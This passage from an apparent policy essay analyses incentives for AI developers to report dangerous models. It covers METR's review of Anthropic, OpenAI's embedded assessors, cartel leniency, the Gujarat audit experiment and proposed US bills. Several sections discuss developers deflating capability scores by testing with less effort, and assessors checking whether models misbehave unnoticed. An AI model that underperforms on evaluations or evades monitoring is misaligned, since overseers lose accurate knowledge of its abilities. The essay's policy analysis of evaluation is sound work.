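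METR's first large assessment under this kind of access concerned how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with what METR saw. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

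METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A published figure just under a round number invites suspicion, as does a bank's score just under a bucket boundary. But Anthropic had given METR the private figures that made the comparison possible, which a company trying to hide the result would be unlikely to do.

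METR's own estimate also depended heavily on its choices. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is the problem Ding's model describes. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also neither requested nor received access to the unreleased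 models, so it reviewed Anthropic's measurements without repeating them.

OpenAI announced a narrower programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first projects examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, so no assessor in this phase is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's dangerous-capability scores are too low.

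In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

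The terms restrict what the assessors may publish:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
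- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This is normal practice for security flaws. If assessors found that a capability test had been too weak, the delay would let the company run a better one before the finding was published, which would be good as long as the assessors could still report the original score.

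Both assessors kept the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Readers who know about a refusal can ask why the company refused, a little like buyers asking why Grossman's box of apples has no label. But they can't safely assume the worst, because the developer may only be protecting trade secrets.

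## Common features of the cases, and rules that make self-referral honest

Assessors inside AI companies see more than regulators usually do, but they work on terms the developer has accepted. In each of the other cases, too, a company with a stake in the label controls part of the evidence for it.

| Case | Trigger | Who measures | Main cost | Main benefit | Usual distortion | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
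| US nonbank financial firms | Council's judgement | The council, partly from company figures | Federal Reserve supervision | Little sign of any | Looking safer | Court |
| Global banks | Score from balance sheets | The bank, under supervisors' definitions | Extra capital | Perhaps cheaper borrowing | Shrinking at year-end | Little beyond supervisors' discretion |
| Medicines | Potential for abuse, or chemical origin | The maker, with FDA review | Late launch, security, paperwork | Limits on rivals' products | Looking less open to abuse | Petition, hearing, court |
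| EU systemic-risk models | Training compute, or Commission's decision | The developer | Safety duties and exposure to fines | Little without a public list | Looking weaker, though evidence is thin | Rebuttal, court |
| US covered frontier models | Classified hacking test | The NSA | Delay of up to 30 days | Possible seal of approval | Unknown | None in the order |
| Developers' own labels | Company's thresholds | The developer, sometimes with outsiders | Safeguards and delay | Prestige and customers | Either direction | Company can reinterpret its rule |

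Companies that want to escape a label generally change whatever is easiest to change. Banks cut derivatives because they could do so without losing real business, and Meta stopped businesses from selling on a service that brought it few business users. An AI developer's easiest option is usually to put less effort into a test, which is even easier than those changes and leaves less evidence.

Nearly all the appeals in the table are ways to remove a designation. Wrongful failures to designate a company last longer than wrongful designations, because only wrongly designated companies complain. Drug law is the main exception, since any interested party can petition for tighter control of someone else's product. Rivals can file these petitions for their own motives, but the petitions also bring in evidence that the product's maker would never have submitted.

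The cases differ most in whether anyone has a second measurement to compare with the first. Supervisors had banks' figures for September and March, and the European Commission could compare Bing with Google. Nobody had an independent figure for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models until outsiders ran their own tests. The AI cases are also the only ones where much of the label's value is prestige, so rules borrowed from finance or medicine tend to guard against hiding capabilities but not against exaggerating them.

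### Lighter treatment for those who come forward

Authorities often punish people less if they confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out when this makes sense. In its model, someone who has done something harmful can either report it and pay a fixed amount, r, or stay silent. The authority examines people with probability p and fines those it catches an amount s. Staying silent therefore costs ps on average, and people who don't mind risk will report if r is no larger than that. If the fine is $1 million and the authority examines one person in five, it can offer to settle for $200,000 and expect everyone responsible to accept.

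The offer doesn't make the harmful act more tempting, because the expected penalty is the same as before, but it does save the authority work. An authority that examines a fifth of 100 firms must examine 20. If 30 of the firms report themselves, it needs to examine only a fifth of the other 70, which is 14. Firms that report also face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one, which is a further benefit if they dislike risk.

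A strong developer refers its model under the same condition, with r as the net cost of the label. In the formal model, too, a discount can't replace inspection. If p is zero, developers face no penalty for staying silent, so they won't accept any cost to refer their models.

Exaggeration doesn't arise in Kaplow and Shavell's model because confessing brings only a penalty, so no innocent person confesses. A weak AI developer, however, may badly want its model to be designated as dangerous. Their basic model also assumes that an examination always reveals the truth, and capability tests are far from that reliable. Having a dangerous AI model isn't itself an offence, so a penalty would have to attach to the failure to report it. American environmental law has a precedent. Kaplow and Shavell note that a company may face fines or imprisonment for failing to report a release of hazardous substances,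 apart from any penalty for the release.

The best-known test of the idea is leniency for members of cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. The US Justice Department had offered leniency since 1978 but received only about one application a year. In August 1993 it made the terms much more generous and, above all, more predictable. The first company to confess before an investigation began would automatically escape prosecution, and so would its employees if they cooperated. A company could still qualify after an investigation had started. Scott Hammond, a senior antitrust official at the department, said in 2001 that applications had risen more than tenfold and that the programme had exposed more violations in five years than search warrants, secret recordings and informants combined.

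Hammond was praising his own department's programme, and a rise in confessions doesn't show that there are fewer cartels, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) instead worked out how the number of discovered cartels should change if leniency succeeded. Discoveries should jump just after the reform, as members of existing cartels rush to confess, and then fall below their old level as fewer new cartels form. He found this pattern when he examined every indictment and information report (a formal charge filed without a grand jury) from 1985 to 2005. His estimates imply that the reform raised the rate of detection by about 60 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by about the same proportion.

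The later fall could in principle mean the surviving cartels had become better at hiding. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Steffen Brenner studied the European Union's first leniency programme and found no clear sign that it deterred cartels. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally leads people to form fewer cartels, though some studies find higher prices in the cartels that still form.

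A cartel member confesses largely because another member might do so first. A developer that has hidden a dangerous capability usually has no co-conspirator, so an offer of leniency alone doesn't create the same pressure to confess. Its employees, test partners and outside assessors could create some of that pressure if the law protected them or paid them for reporting concealment. In the invented example, raising the chance of exposure from 20 to 50 per cent would reduce the penalty needed to deter hiding from $750 million to $300 million, without any change in the label.

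For AI models, the same discount should go to every developer that comes forward before the authority asks. Restricting it to whoever reports first would be a mistake, because the leading developer would nearly always get the discount, and it already gets most of the prestige. A follower whose model reached the same level six months later would face the full delay and have more reason to hide the model's capabilities.

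### Certainty as a reward

Some companies report themselves mainly to learn how the regulator will treat them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Filing is mandatory for some deals but voluntary for most. A full review can take months. A shorter type of filing gets an answer within 30 days, though the committee may respond by asking for a full filing.

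In return, a cleared deal is usually safe. The committee can reopen it only in narrow circumstances, such as when the parties gave false or incomplete information or broke the conditions they had accepted. If the parties never filed, the committee can review the deal years later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, without seeking clearance. The committee objected in 2019, and Kunlun had to sell. Kunlun received about $600 million, well over twice what it had paid, but few buyers would want to depend on a forced sale going that well.

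Legal certainty could be a particularly useful reward because it is worth more to strong developers than to weak ones. Suppose a developer that stays silent has a 50 per cent chance of a sudden 19-day recall, like Anthropic's in June 2026, and referral reduces the chance to 10 per cent. The strong developer in the invented example earns $10 million a day, so it gains $76 million from this protection. The weak developer earns $1 million a day and would gain at most $7.6 million, and probably less, since officials have little reason to recall a harmless model. Prestige, by contrast, is worth at least as much to a weak developer as to a strong one.

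On its own, $76 million would cover only about half of what the label costs the strong developer. A government also couldn't responsibly promise to ignore dangers that emerge after a referral, because a model, unlike a completed company sale, may become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or finds a better way of prompting it. It could agree not to punish a developer for dangers missed in an honest referral, and to give notice before suspending a referred model except in an emergency. Anthropic had worked with government testers before its June launch and got neither of these protections.

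### The invented example on new terms

A government could also reward self-referral with a shorter delay. Suppose it keeps a model off the market for 10 days instead of 30 if the developer comes forward voluntarily. The strong developer then loses $100 million in earnings instead of $300 million. It still spends $50 million on safeguards and gains $200 million from contracts, so it comes out $50 million ahead instead of $150 million behind, and would refer itself without the threat of a penalty. Any developer that earns less than $15 million a day would now gain from the label, compared with $5 million a day under the 30-day delay.

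The shorter delay also raises the label's value to the weak developer, from $120 million to $140 million, though it helps the developers that deserve the label much more. At a 50 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty needed to stop the weak developer from exaggerating therefore rises from $240 million to $280 million.

The delay also gives the people who run hospitals and power networks time to prepare, so 10 days of warning are worse than 30. But 10 days from every strong developer add up to more warning than 30 days from fewer than a third of them. Under the original terms, without penalties, the strong developer in the example doesn't come forward at all.

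A heavier penalty could deter a weak developer from falsely claiming that its model is dangerous. The law could make it give up the contracts as well as pay a fine. If a developer that is caught loses the whole $140 million gain, an additional penalty of $140 million is enough. That is still a very large sum for a company that takes in $365 million a year, and a start-up that has spent its investors' money may not be able to pay it. Large penalties for exaggeration also frighten developers that are honestly unsure about their models, which are the ones an authority most wants to hear from.

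Another answer is to stop the label from bringing in contracts. Suppose government agencies and other customers ran their own tests and bought from whichever developer passed, designated or not. The strong developer would win the $200 million either way, so the label's only effect would be a $150 million loss from safeguards and a 10-day delay. The weak developer would lose $60 million by taking the label, so it would stop asking for it. This removes the weak developer's incentive to exaggerate but gives the strong developer as much reason to hide its capabilities as it had at the start.

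An independent test resolves the conflict if it comes after referral and before any of the benefits. Suppose a developer that refers its model pays a deposit of $10 million and hands the model to an outside team for testing. If the team finds the model dangerous, the developer gets its deposit back along with the label, the 10-day delay and the chance to compete for the contracts. Otherwise, the developer loses the deposit and gets no label. In this example, the test finds a strong model dangerous 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 5 per cent of the time.

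The weak developer now has a 5 per cent chance of gaining $140 million and a 95 per cent chance of losing $10 million. It would lose $2.5 million on average if it applied, so it does not apply. The strong developer expects to gain about $47 million.

| Terms | Value of referral to strong developer | Value to weak developer | Penalty that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days' delay | −$150 million | +$120 million | Above $750 million for hiding, $240 million for exaggerating |
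| 10 days' delay | +$50 million | +$140 million | Above $280 million for exaggerating |
| 10 days, contracts available without the label | −$150 million | −$60 million | Above $750 million for hiding |
| 10 days, independent test and $10 million deposit | +$47 million | −$2.5 million | None |

A $10 million deposit is as effective as a $280 million penalty because the test comes before the reward, so nobody has to catch the developer afterwards. A developer that thinks its model is equally likely to be strong or weak would still expect to gain about $22 million by referring it. A poor test would require a much larger deposit. If weak models passed 30 per cent of the time, the deposit would have to be at least $60 million, which few small companies would risk.

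Private customers complicate the scheme because the application itself may impress them. The authority could keep applications confidential until the test is over. The scheme still wouldn't attract a developer that earns $20 million a day. The label would cost that developer $50 million even with a 10-day delay, so at a 20 per cent chance of exposure it would apply only if the penalty were above $250 million. The test would keep out false alarms, but an authority would still need a way to find the most valuable models when their owners don't apply.

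### Who chooses and pays the tester

All this depends on testers who have no reason to please the developer. The best evidence on how to find such testers comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, carried out with the state's pollution regulator.

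Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their emissions. Auditors had to have suitable degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

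The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

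Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the audit readings in the comparison falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, and a regulator is less likely to investigate a plant under the limit than one over it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules during the same season, and they too reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' honesty.

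The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Their operators apparently now expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted. An AI developer that expected an accurate test might similarly spend more on safeguards and less on managing its score.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the lottery from the effects of the repeat visits and the higher fee. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Even with checks, an auditor whom the plant could dismiss would still want a reputation for leniency.

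The new rules did not reduce the share of plants that avoided audits altogether. In each of the two years, about 30 per cent of the plants under the new rules submitted no report, much the same as before the experiment. Better testers improve the reports that companies submit, but a separate rule has to make companies submit them.

AI developers are also much harder to audit than small textile plants. Several engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chemical in a plant's pipe with the same equipment, but only a handful of organizations can test a leading AI model properly, and some specialise in one kind of danger. A lottery among three assessors would add little randomness, and it might assign a biology specialist to judge hacking. Researchers who test AI models may also hope to work for the developers one day, which a central fund can't prevent.

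The repeat visits look easier to copy. A government body could have a different team rerun a fifth of the official tests, using the same version of the model and a positive control, and pay assessors partly by how closely the two sets of results agreed. Because single scores vary by chance, it would have to judge each assessor on many tests.

Recent American rules mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where companies chose and paid their own auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the largest developers would hire their own verification organization. The government would license the verifiers, and they would see unredacted material. Both measures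 help, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the arrangement still failed. If developers paid into a common fund and an official chose the verifier, the rest of the bill could stay as it is.

### Making ignorance expensive

In the original version of the example, a developer that thought its model had a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous saved at least $75 million by not testing it. A duty to test makes skipping the test much easier to punish, because an authority notices at once when a required report doesn't arrive, whereas a concealed result leaves no obvious gap. Since the developer is almost certain to be caught, a penalty slightly above the amount it saved is enough to deter it. Stopping a developer from hiding a result it already has takes a penalty of $750 million.

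The shorter delay reduces the problem further. If the label is worth $50 million to a strong developer, a test with a 50 per cent chance of leading to it is worth $25 million, and the developer will run the test voluntarily if it costs less than that.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a duty of this kind in June, along with outside evaluators and continuing disclosure of results, risks and incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that the duty would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test covers a rich laboratory with no sales yet, which New York's revenue trigger would not cover. Anthropic also wanted the government to have the legal power to block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks. Because Anthropic already tests its models extensively,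 the duty would probably add less to its costs than to those of a rival that doesn't, but that is not a good reason to oppose testing.

The greater difficulty is that a developer can obey the duty and still test badly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the evaluations and audits in one federal blueprint relied on methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". METR and others have moved into developers' offices since that objection was published in June, but there is still no certified profession of AI assessors. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, likewise concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation system. For now, a law could at least require what testers already know how to do, such as switching off safeguards, running a positive control and reporting every attempt, and leave the choice of test to an agency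 that can change it quickly.

### Gradual duties and repeated measurement

One way to avoid a cliff is to increase the duties gradually. Suppose a model that scores 50 out of 100 on a hacking test faces no delay, each further point adds a day and a half, and a model that scores 70 or more waits the full 30 days. A model that scores 61 waits 16 and a half days. Hiding two points would shorten that wait by only three days, whereas with a cliff at 60 it would eliminate the full 30-day delay.

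For a developer in this range, the gradual rule weakens the temptation much as the NSA's secret threshold does, by spreading the consequences over many scores. But the gradual rule is public, so the developer knows its obligations and can't claim afterwards that it had no way of knowing them.

The bill that became the July version of the FRONTIER Act took a step in this direction, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers formed a third group. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its post in April 2026 to add "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains alongside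 its critical ones. These could give it a similar intermediate step.

Duties that rise in steps still give developers a small incentive to stay just below each step, as the banks near bucket boundaries show. Some duties can't be phased in, since a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't. Like a secret threshold, gradual duties also give more developers a slight reason to lower their scores, so the rule works best alongside tests that make it hard to hide capabilities.

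Measuring a figure over a longer period helps when a company can change it for a day. The same FRONTIER draft counted development spending over a rolling 36 months, so a developer could not avoid coverage by postponing a large purchase until after the end of the year. A yearly average makes sense for a bank's derivatives but not for capability, because a model that can break into a power company in December is dangerous even if it couldn't in March. The authority should look for the highest ability that testers can reproduce, and should test again when the developer adds tools or more training.

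Taking the highest score makes mistaken designations more likely, because each additional test is another chance for random error to push a model over the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60, a model's true score is 58, and random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. One test would wrongly put the model over the threshold 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of five tests would do so 58 per cent of the time. If the authority designated a model only after a separate test confirmed the high score, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 9 per cent. A model with a true score of 62 would still be designated about 84 per cent of the time.

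Repeated tests also cost money and take up the time of scarce assessors. Developers replace their models so often that a yearly test might cover a product nobody uses any more. Testing whenever a model's abilities change substantially would work better than testing on a fixed schedule, provided someone other than the developer can decide when that has happened.

### Government hazard levels

Under several proposals before Washington, developers would no longer set the threshold themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies write a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents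 and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the most advanced developers with full access to their facilities and models.

Published levels would remove the main obstacle to honest self-assessment under Executive Order 14409, since a developer could tell roughly how its model compared with them before asking anyone. They would also allow comparisons between companies, which OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's safety levels don't. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complains that the administration regularly holds up releases on unspecified criteria, and published levels would address that too. Government examiners don't depend on developers for business, so the proposal avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

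The proposal borrows its levels from nuclear sites and biological laboratories, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The Energy Department can classify a nuclear facility largely by the kind and quantity of radioactive material inside it, which officials can measure directly. A model's hazard level would depend on the same tests and elicitation choices as a company's own threshold, so a developer that wanted a lower level could make its model perform worse. Six months is also a short time to define levels for abilities that specialists still disagree about, though the agencies could start with hacking, where the tests are best.

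*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* doesn't offer developers lighter treatment for reporting their own models. It relies on examiners to notice what developers don't report, which is reasonable if there are enough examiners and they are skilled enough. Its penalties are narrower. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks or misrepresented their systems' "capabilities or safety". This rightly covers exaggeration as well as concealment, but companies would be liable only for resulting harm. A developer that exaggerated its model's abilities to win a contract might cause no provable harm, at least until the military relied on an ability the model didn't have.

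On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues compared the three main bills Congress can choose from. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. These two bills would rely on independent verification organizations, whereas the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Testing before internal use would close a gap in the present order, which lets a developer keep a dangerous model from the NSA by not releasing it.

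Self-referral would still matter under a licensing system that required approval for every advanced model. Someone would have to decide whether a model is advanced enough to need a licence, and a developer just below the line would have the same reasons as before to make its model look weak. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, and several generations of models will probably have been replaced by then. Self-referral will therefore matter for some time even if Congress acts quickly.

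The July FRONTIER draft set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, much closer than New York's to what the example requires. A developer that hid its model's abilities for a year could owe $365 million. At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty would be $73 million, about half of what the strong developer saves by hiding under a 30-day delay. With a 22-day delay, the same penalty would be just enough to make it come forward.

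### Reporting without designation

An authority that mainly wants information could ask for it separately from the label. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for capabilities that both attackers and defenders can use. Developers and independent researchers would send evidence of a new capability to a government coordinator. Before the public knew about the capability, the coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare for it. Software companies already have a similar practice, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing.

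In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at attacking software. The government and the company then use that ability to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to an openly available biological design tool make it better at designing pathogens. No developer could hold that tool back, but officials could start work on countermeasures.

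A private report brings no prestige, so a weak developer gains nothing by exaggerating. If the report also causes no delay, filing it costs a strong developer little. If preparing the report takes $1 million of staff time and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, a penalty of just over $5 million is enough to make the strong developer file it, compared with $750 million for the original label. Confidentiality also helps with the problem in Ding's model, in which competitors learn from a public warning how far ahead the sender is.

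Reporting has few drawbacks for developers only while they believe that a report won't lead to designation. If the coordinator hands every serious report to the NSA, a developer will weigh the 30-day delay when deciding whether to report. Barring the coordinator from passing any reports to the NSA would be hard to defend, because officials who knew of an imminent danger could not keep it to themselves. A workable compromise might let the regulator act on a report but guarantee the developer that filed it the shorter delay and protection from penalties.

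O'Brien and colleagues recognise that vague definitions can produce too many reports as well as too few. A company may report everything because it fears punishment for silence, or nothing because it doubts that the law protects its reports. They point to the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, where large volumes of reports from technology companies have caused trouble for the people who sort them. They propose that the government and developers together write a common language for describing capabilities and ranking their urgency.

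They also recommended stronger reporting requirements that would build on a duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Gold Eagle now does part of the coordinator's job for individual software flaws. A developer that learned its model could find thousands of flaws would also have the capability itself to report. A clearinghouse for capabilities would need to accept that report before the model had found any flaws.
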